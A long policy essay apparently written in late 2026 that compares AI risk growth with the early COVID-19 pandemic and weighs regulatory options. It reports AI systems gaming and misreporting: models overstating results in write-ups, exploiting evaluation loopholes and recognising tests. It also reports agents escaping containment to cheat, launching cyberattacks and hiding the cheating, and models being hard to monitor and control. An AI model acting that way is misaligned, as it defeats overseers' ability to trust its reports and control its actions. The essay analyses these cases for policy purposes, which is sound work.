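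The gap between benchmarks and real work may be large even inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI with time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from other benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of time horizon doubled every 131 days, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 22 months behind the benchmarks. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so time horizons for real work may take longer to double. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those time horizons directly.

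Even a perfect measure of AI ability would not measure harm. Deaths from COVID-19 rose in step with infections because a roughly constant share of infected people died. Nobody has found a similar ratio between AI ability and harm. If harm were proportional to the square root of the time horizon, waiting a year would multiply harm by 2.6. If it were proportional to the square, waiting a year would multiply harm by 48. Harm could also stay close to zero until models could complete some dangerous task from start to finish, and then jump. A low success rate might be enough to cause harm if an attacker could keep trying.

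How much harm a model does depends on how many people use it, what they use it for and what defences they face. Defenders can use the same models, for instance to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers can exploit them. Researchers therefore have to measure the harm to find out whether it is growing exponentially.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security professionals had developed such tools to test defences, but attackers combined them with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models.

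The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting only known kinds of weakness. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, so an unprotected system that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. The tools were also easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

Japan has published some of the clearest numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's figures for unauthorised access, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the total for September.

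| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

These figures do not fit exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Between June and September the daily rate rose by at least half, which implies a doubling time of five months or less. From September to early October it rose fivefold in about three weeks, or doubled roughly every ten days. Growth may have accelerated sharply, but a one-time increase or a change in what companies reported could produce the same jump.

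A step increase in attacks would make sense if many attackers started using the new tools at about the same time. The British agency also dates the rise to September, which supports this explanation. Tools can spread quickly from one attacker to another, as a virus does, but the spread slows once most people who want them have them. Attacks would then settle at a higher level instead of doubling indefinitely.

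The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks. Many companies store data with the same cloud provider, so one successful attack can lead all of them to file reports. *Double Trouble* describes such cases as increasingly common, and the headline of a later Nippon.com article, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests the same. If 20 attacks on providers had affected 25 companies each, they would account for 500 of the 830 reports. The other 330 would still mean twice as many reports per day as in September.

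The commission had already received more than a thousand reports the previous year, so a new reporting duty does not explain the jump. But companies report a breach when they discover it, which may be long after it began. News of the attacks may have led more companies to check their systems and find old breaches. If the new tools are easier to detect than human attackers, companies may also be discovering a larger share of attacks. As with COVID-19 testing, a change in the share detected distorts the apparent growth rate.

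Another count shows a smaller increase. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives 193 cyber incidents at Japanese companies in October, up 138% on September. That is an increase by a factor of 2.4, compared with about five for the commission's daily rate. The two counts cover different things, and the lower one would fit with a single attack often producing many reports.

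The most likely explanation is that attacks did step up, but shared providers made the increase look larger than it was. Nobody knows how many of the Japanese breaches involved AI, although *Double Trouble* reports that many probably did. Several more months of data, with each attack counted once, would show whether the number of attacks has levelled off or is still doubling.

### Could AI progress feed itself?

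An AI model that helps researchers build a better model is the closest parallel to one infection causing others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this was already happening at the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

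If time horizons also began to grow twice as fast, their doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 65. They would then grow 48-fold during a one-year wait, instead of 6.9-fold.

One speedup does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research s times faster, but the next doubling needs h times as much research because the easier improvements come first. The next doubling then takes h/s times as long as the last. Growth stays exponential if s equals h, accelerates if s is larger and slows if h is larger.

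If s is 1.1 and h is 1, and the first doubling takes 131 days, the next takes 119, the one after that 108, and so on. Any number of later doublings would fit into about four years. Growth cannot be unlimited, so these values could not hold for ever, just as an epidemic cannot keep doubling once it runs out of people to infect. But a government that assumed a constant doubling time could be badly wrong well before growth reached its limit.

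Some forecasters expect this kind of acceleration soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Before the assessment, the team member who expected the fastest progress gave even odds of this happening before 2029. Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

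*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, points the other way. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

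Epoch's result is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research without having the important ideas. If programming takes up half of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project could go only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. AI would have to take over more of that half, including choosing what to try, before research could accelerate much further. Epoch directly tested how well models choose what to try, and the two that had not seen the answer did badly.

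### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

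If they are right, a year's wait matters less than the delay formula suggests, because a sevenfold increase in time horizons would not have a sevenfold effect on the world within the year. A hospital, for example, must test an AI system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before letting the system choose treatments. METR's description of its tasks supports part of this argument, since most jobs, unlike those tasks, involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

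The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because criminals do not need an employer's approval or a safety review before they use a new tool, while budgets and procedures slow down the organisations they attack. David Chismon, an NCSC official, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. If he is right, slow adoption by defenders could increase the harm instead of limiting it.

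The NCSC found that good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience. Tools that harm one organisation can fail against another that has fixed its known weaknesses. Fixing them would reduce harm whichever view of the growth rate is right.

AI companies are another exception, because they can use a new model in their own research before anyone outside has approved or bought it. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to stop their research from accelerating, although they would still need computing power and people to judge the results.

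### What governments can see

The nearest equivalents of COVID-19 case counts and hospital data for AI are incident reports, model tests and the findings of outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.

Japan's reporting system shows how useful incident reports can be. The commission published figures up to 16 October by the end of that month, and within days the government promised emergency measures. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, and the reporting period starts only when a company discovers the breach. Tracking AI risk with the system would also require knowing which attacks involved AI, and victims may be unable to tell.

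British officials saw that more software weaknesses were being found before they saw more attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were already finding and fixing far more weaknesses than before, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements may refer to different data, but they suggest a detection lag of up to two months. By December the agency was writing of a "major step change" in what AI could do for attackers (NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

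Tests can reveal an AI model's dangerous ability before anyone uses it to do harm, whereas COVID-19 case counts could only show infections that had already happened. But METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time horizon test and does not test every important model. It publishes these results only for publicly available models, so they do not cover the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

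Some AI models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which a virus cannot do. OpenAI reported more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in earlier models, in a safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

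Evaluators with regular access to a company can see what public tests miss. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

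METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of such access. Outsiders could not have produced its estimate from public data. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions about risk and said where they depended on redacted evidence, but other researchers cannot fully check them.

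British scientists outside SAGE had the same difficulty in March 2020. They could at least estimate the doubling time from public case counts, whereas much of the data on an AI company's research exists only inside the company. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can compel a bank to cooperate, but METR's staff have only the access that Anthropic gives them. Companies without such agreements remain harder for outsiders to examine.

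### Which parts of the comparison hold

| Part of the comparison | COVID-19 in early 2020 | AI in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the cause | Infections doubled about every three days | Time horizons doubled about every 131 days | Holds for tasks that a program can mark, but AI grows far more slowly |
| Growth in harm | Deaths rose in step with infections | Reported breaches jumped in one country | Exponential growth not shown |
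| Growth that feeds itself | Each infected person infected two or three others | AI speeds up research but is poor at inventing new methods | Holds in part, and could become stronger |
| What slows growth | People met less often | Organisations adopt AI slowly and can fix their weaknesses | Holds for most uses, but less for attacks and AI research |
| Detection lag | Case reports came about 11 days after infection | Breaches may go unnoticed for months, and companies test models privately | Holds, but the lag varies with the kind of harm |

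A lag matters more when growth is fast. With infections doubling every three days, the 11.4-day lag in German case reports hid a roughly 14-fold rise. If a company used a new model privately for four months before outsiders could measure it, the public figures would be about one doubling behind. Governments can therefore follow AI ability more closely than they could follow the virus, as long as evaluators keep making harder tests and companies give them access.

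Officials are less able to predict harm from AI than they were to predict deaths from COVID-19. In March 2020 they knew that more infections would soon mean more deaths, even if they were unsure how many. An official who learns that AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI systems can complete) have doubled cannot tell whether cyberattacks will double, hardly change or increase tenfold.

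## How much evidence AI policy should wait for

Officials who cannot tell how much harm the next AI model will do still have to decide whether to regulate it now. In March 2020, ministers could expect better data on the virus within weeks, but evidence about some AI risks may take years to appear. People disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who worked on it. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive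 evidence may leave society exposed.

The report recommends no policies and does not say which mistake would be worse. That probably depends on the risk, because the evidence is much better for some risks than for others. Researchers have solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's ability to find weaknesses in software. For dangers that depend on future models, they rely on theory, laboratory studies and modelling.

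AI companies have already faced the dilemma over biological weapons. In 2025 several of them tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards instead of waiting to see whether anyone misused them. In effect, they reversed the burden of proof by acting because they could not show that the models were safe. The companies could later remove any safeguards that proved unnecessary.

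Evidence can also arrive sooner than expected. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, in which they would operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio told the council to act now. Some of what had been theoretical had by then happened, although these incidents do not show that people would be unable to regain control. A government that decided in February to wait for real cases would have had some within seven months, but only after the agents had carried out the attacks.

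### Should a lack of evidence delay new rules?

Almost everyone in this dispute says that governments should base policy on evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed American rules, points out that two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation both instructed federal agencies to do so. People disagree about what counts as evidence, and about what a government may do before it has enough.

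In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and said regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines.

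Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote these statements and argue that such a high standard favours inaction. They start from the premise that existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, in 1986. If every launch had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row, so the successes were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

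Casper and colleagues also cite the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent decades calling for more research and so delayed regulation long after the harm was clear. Finally, they distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report the results. They argue that a poor understanding of AI can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

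They list 15 such rules. These include requiring companies to register their most capable models, report serious incidents, describe their security measures and let outside experts assess the risks, as well as protecting employees who report violations. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and Britain had adopted only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI.

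The premise about bias is convincing, but the bias can make the risks look smaller or larger than they are. A company may hide an embarrassing failure, but researchers get more attention for alarming results than for reassuring ones, and a developer that calls its model dangerous is also advertising the model's capabilities.

The argument from history is weaker. By 1954 the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies asked for more evidence while hiding what they had. But someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe may not have seen good evidence that it will. John Ioannidis asked for better data on the virus in March 2020 for the same reason.

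The distinction between process and substantive rules is the most useful part of the argument, provided that process rules are inexpensive to follow. Casper and colleagues think the burden is usually light, and that leading companies have already promised to take many of these steps. Critics disagree. *AI 2027*, a blog post from From the New World, cites an estimate that one proposed American reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, more than half a working year for one employee. At $200 an hour, that would cost $228,000. This would add about 0.1% to the cost of developing a leading AI system, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. The same rule could ruin a start-up with five employees, and the post warns that dozens of such rules would protect large companies from new competitors. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply only to models above a certain cost or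 amount of computing power, which would exempt most small companies.

They also answer the objection that reporting rules lead to stricter ones. They reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information about what it is using. It seems at least as likely that a government will learn from the reports that AI is dangerous and still not adopt stricter rules. In autumn 2020 the English government had good data on infections and still rejected a short lockdown.

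The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, whose 2024 article Casper and colleagues criticise, demand a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. Both positions therefore allow a government to require incident reports now and wait for better evidence before it bans a model. They leave open what it should do when only a substantive rule would prevent permanent harm.

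SB 1047 was hard to judge by this standard because it combined both kinds of rules. It would have required developers to write safety plans and undergo audits, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. On the evidence available in 2024, a legislator could have supported the plans and audits but rejected the limit on releases.

### Policy that produces evidence

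After his veto, Newsom asked three Californian academics and policy experts for advice. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a broader view of evidence than the governor had. They count historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make a system fail, as well as harm already observed. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage.

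They add that a government may lose its best chance to act while it waits. Early internet engineers built networks for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and it compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained. By the time businesses and households were using the internet, replacing its basic design cost far more than building in security at the start would have.

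Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommend process rules. They want companies to publish more about their safety practices, outside experts to check those claims, and governments to collect reports of harm once a model is in use. Like Casado, they advise policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, but they want rules that would help to measure it, whereas Casado would wait until researchers have measured it.

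The nuclear example is easier than most questions about AI, because a simulation is only as good as the theory behind it, and physicists understood the chain reaction before they built the bomb. In 2020 epidemiologists could calculate from a doubling time when hospitals would fill up, but they were much worse at predicting how people would behave, as the forecast for Sweden showed. Tests can show that an AI model is able to write an attack program, but estimating how many people will use it and how well their victims will defend themselves requires the same kind of guess about behavior.

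The historical comparisons also need care, because in all three cases that Bommasani and colleagues chose (internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels), the early warnings were right. They looked for moments when regulation could have made a difference, so they had little reason to include a warning that turned out to be wrong. Their cases illustrate how waiting can go wrong but cannot be used to estimate how often it does. They write that inaction will be extremely harmful if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but they do not know whether those people are.

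Many researchers support the call for more information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, recommends that governments set up reporting systems to make the leading developers more transparent. Researchers need governments' help because only companies have the data.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes this role for one of the field's largest research conferences. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023, so the conference would need to guard against their influence. In March 2020, SAGE gave ministers a consensus doubling time that was wrong and left out the Manchester estimate, which was closer to the truth. A scientific panel on AI could avoid this by publishing minority estimates alongside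 the majority view.

### Would existing law be enough?

Other writers think that governments need few new AI laws or none. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He begins with President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and rarely agrees with Trump. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the government could watch for bad uses of AI through the existing criminal and civil justice system. Khan wrote that existing laws had no exemption for AI.

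Lind is sceptical of industry self-regulation because most of its successes come from fields that can do the public relatively little harm. He is also sceptical of a comprehensive AI law. In his view there is no "one" AI, only a tool with particular uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, likewise wants governments to start with existing law. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* summarises the economist's more general argument that attempts to predict and regulate the social effects of new technology have often been misguided or harmful, since inventions from the printing press to the internet had consequences nobody foresaw.

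Khan's statement supports Lind less than he suggests. She also wrote that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which supports enforcement but leaves room for new rules. Lind's point about separate uses works well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because health regulators already know what good advice looks like. It works less well when one model serves hospitals, banks and software companies, because a flaw in that model can cause trouble in all of them and no single regulator is responsible for finding it.

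Courts also usually act after the harm. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but only up to the value of what it could lose. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, a court cannot make it pay for most of it. Cochrane's argument is a good reason to prefer rules that legislators can easily change. It does not show that it is safe to have no rules, because people who cannot foresee a technology's benefits cannot foresee its harms either.

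An old law can cover a new threat, as when British ministers ordered a national lockdown under a public health law from 1984. Sweden's government, by contrast, had to wait until January 2021 for a law that let it close businesses. Officials could check in advance which case AI resembles by asking what they could legally do if a company discovered tomorrow that its newest model was dangerous.

### Arguments that use the pandemic directly

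In 2020 some AI safety researchers asked what the pandemic implied for a future in which AI becomes powerful gradually, over years. Many people had assumed that gradual progress would be fairly safe, because society could learn from smaller failures, notice warning signs and agree on the problem in time. Society had all of these opportunities with COVID-19. Governments had the experience of SARS and clear warnings in January, yet they wasted February, and some commentators were still comparing the virus to flu in March. The more pessimistic researchers concluded that gradual progress might be little safer than a sudden leap unless institutions improved.

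Other researchers objected that governments had reacted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for AI. The British government announced a lockdown 61 days after SAGE's first meeting. Infections that double every three days would double about 20 times in that period, whereas AI time horizons would grow by less than 40% at their recent rate. The researchers also noted that developers can decline to release a dangerous AI model, while nobody decides whether a new virus appears.

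The rest of the pandemic supports the pessimists more than the first two months did. In autumn 2020 the British governments had experience, data and advance warning, and most of them still acted late. But Australia and New Zealand responded early, and regulators authorised vaccines within a year. Governments reacted in March 2020 partly because they could see hospitals filling up in Italy. AI may never produce such an obvious sign of danger, in which case governments would take longer than two months to react.

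In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen use the pandemic to argue for acting early. They describe AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts whose combined behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. New abilities can appear suddenly, and a fault in one widely used model can spread through everything built on it. By the time people understand such a system, it may be too late to intervene. The case for strong intervention may therefore get weaker over time, even as the evidence gets better. They compare this to lockdowns and border closures, which they say are far more effective, and so easier to justify, before a virus has spread too widely to contain.

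The comparison fits border closures well. Fifty infected travellers a day cause the whole epidemic in a country that has no cases, but add only 0.5% to new infections in a country that already has 10,000 a day. The comparison fits lockdowns less well, because reducing contact slows an epidemic at any stage. Starting earlier would have prevented more deaths in England, but the British inquiry still thought a lockdown was justified on 23 March.

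Kolt and colleagues also infer too quickly that early measures are "more justifiable" because they are "more effective". Early in an outbreak, a government is less sure that the threat is real. Suppose a measure would prevent ten times as much harm now as it would next year, but the threat looks 20 times as likely to be real by then. The expected benefit of acting now is half that of acting next year. Their argument is strongest for threats that are already fairly likely and that nobody can contain once they have spread.

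Opponents of AI regulation draw on different parts of the pandemic. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit's 2019 prediction that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, which it contrasts with the 7 million killed by COVID-19 in three years. But that figure covers only the deaths that countries reported. WHO has estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, even with lockdowns and, later, vaccines. The prediction was still too high, but it was a much better guide than assuming nothing serious would happen. A list of only failed warnings also can't be used to estimate how often warnings fail.

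Several comparisons are mostly about panic. Lind's headline calls the fear of AI extinction the new COVID panic, and the line beneath it says that rushed regulation is bad regulation, but he opens his case by arguing that existing law is adequate. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) asks for a pause on the panic instead of a pause on AI. Strom's *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026) argues that the alarm pushes society towards controls that benefit elites. Panic can produce bad rules, and some groups may gain from them. But whether people are panicking is a separate question from whether the danger is real, since some people panicked in March 2020 when hospitals were in fact about to fill up.

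Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that governments stop learning from their mistakes when they act to prevent a catastrophe, because they can present failures as necessary, keep information secret on security grounds and make other people bear the consequences. The article finds little in the pandemic to suggest that AI regulators would resist political pressure or the temptation to expand their powers. The Australian inquiry's findings support part of this, since governments there kept curfews without testing whether they worked. But officials also learned little while they waited to act. Britain ended community testing on 13 March 2020, before any lockdown, and could no longer track much of the epidemic. The argument therefore supports reviewing rules regularly more than it supports having no rules.

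| Argument | What it takes from the pandemic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists about gradual AI progress | Governments ignored warnings in early 2020 | Some countries acted early, and vaccines came quickly |
| Kolt and colleagues | Measures work best before a virus spreads | Lockdowns still helped later, and some lasted too long |
| CSIS | Reported deaths were far below a 2019 prediction | Many deaths went unreported, and countermeasures prevented others |
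| Brownstone Institute | Governments were slow to correct their mistakes | Governments also made costly mistakes by waiting |

### How AI differs from a pandemic

In 2020, officials could use the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 2009 and the SARS outbreak of 2003 to estimate roughly how often a new virus becomes a disaster. Nobody has a comparable record for highly capable AI. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against, and so policymakers should not act on them. But the same objection applies to an estimate of zero, and a government that does nothing is relying on the risk being low. Precedent can also mislead. British planners started from influenza, and early estimates of how COVID-19 spread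 borrowed a figure from SARS.

The lack of precedent matters more for countermeasures. In January 2020 there was no vaccine, but people already knew that a contagious virus spreads more slowly when they meet less often. There is no such general remedy for AI risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, safeguards are improving, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Developers also understand little of how their models work internally.

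A government that acts early on AI may therefore adopt a rule that does nothing. In the main example of the act-or-wait model, the loss had to be more than three times the cost of the measure to justify acting early. If the measure has only an even chance of working, the loss has to be more than six times the cost. This is another reason to start with rules that produce information, since that information can show which safeguards work before a government requires them.

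Unlike a virus, AI also does a great deal of good. Hospitals, researchers and schools already use it, although unevenly. Lockdowns did heavy harm too, but as a side effect of fighting the virus, whereas a rule that slows down AI can hold back the same models that might help to develop a drug. A false alarm about AI could therefore delay treatments as well as create paperwork, and the people who would have benefited would probably never know. The harm depends on the rule. Requiring a company to report an incident delays almost nothing, while stopping all work on larger models could delay a lot. The Singapore Consensus reports that worries about safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to the use of AI, so some safety rules could even speed up adoption.

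In early 2020 experts disagreed about how many people the virus would kill, but they agreed on how it killed them. With AI, the mechanism itself is often disputed. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) criticises an essay that compared AI to the first weeks of COVID-19, complaining that it described no way for AI to do harm beyond taking people's jobs. It is fair to expect anyone who wants a new law to describe how the harm would happen, and some warnings about AI can do so. The attacks of autumn 2026 had a well-understood mechanism, in which the tools found known weaknesses faster and more cheaply than people could. Loss of control is far more disputed. Bommasani and colleagues report that for this and other risks with only partial evidence, some experts expect no serious harm for decades, while others think it could come within months.

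When a risk has a known mechanism, a government can choose a rule that interrupts it, such as requiring companies to fix known weaknesses in important software. That would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped, because human attackers use the same weaknesses. When the mechanism is in dispute, officials can ask both sides to predict what will happen if they are right. Someone who fears a loss of control might predict that more agents will evade their monitors next year, while a skeptic might predict that evasion will become rarer as developers fix the problem.

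Testing those predictions may be difficult because some AI models can distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has models exploiting loopholes in evaluations. A company may also train its models to pass whichever test a regulator adopts, and attackers can move to models that no regulator oversees.

Ioannidis could reasonably expect a few weeks of random testing to settle how deadly the virus was, because a patient's wishes do not affect the antibodies in their blood. More testing of AI will not necessarily improve the evidence in the same way. If models get better at recognising tests faster than researchers get better at disguising them, next year's results could be less reliable than this year's. A government that plans to wait for better evidence would then have to improve the tests first, for instance by giving outside evaluators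 access to a model's training records and data on its behaviour in ordinary use.

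## Which AI measures can be taken early and undone later

Rules that make AI companies report information cost little and are easy to repeal, but they do not slow down work on a dangerous model or keep it from the public. Companies and governments can slow the work by pausing training or limiting computing power, and can limit public access by withholding a model or releasing it in stages. Governments can lift such measures, but as with pandemic restrictions, they may do so late, and some of the effects may last.

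### Five measures compared

| Measure | What it gains | What it costs | How it ends | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Information, but no extra time | Staff time and some trade secrets | Legislators repeal the rule | A regulator that is too close to the companies |
| Staged release | Evidence from limited use | Later sales, and fewer people helped at first | The company widens or withdraws access | Some ground lost to rivals |
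| Withholding a model | Time to build safeguards | The public cannot use the model | The company releases it | More power for the company that used it privately |
| Pause in training | Time for safety research | Later benefits | Developers resume training | A lead for rivals that kept going |
| Limits on computing power | Slower progress by every developer they cover | Later benefits, and the work of checking chips | The government raises or drops the limit | A tracking system, and an advantage for companies that already have strong models |

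The information in reports to officials can quickly go out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing. At their recent rate, METR's time horizons grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between such reports, so officials need to hear about serious incidents much sooner. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule, but by then the agency that collects the reports may serve the companies it oversees. Companies can also weaken a rule more easily if it is easy to change. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, want regulators to revise AI rules continually as they learn, but acknowledge that this risks regulatory capture.

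In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The company can end access at any point as long as the model runs only on computers it controls. Small trials reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If one user in 10,000 would find a way to do serious harm, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. It takes about 30,000 users to raise that chance to 95%.

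In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to withhold future frontier models, the most capable at a given time, from the public altogether. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Many employees no longer thought it safe to release the companies' strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

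A model that stays inside a company can still do harm. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the company uses the model for its own research, it may pull further ahead of everyone else, and releasing the model later would not undo that lead. The company could let outsiders use the model for purposes such as science and mathematics, but it would still decide who got access.

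A pause in training is useful only if researchers can make use of the extra time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. He thinks spending an extra year or two on safety research now could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The Swedish Corona Commission made a similar case for strict early measures against the virus.

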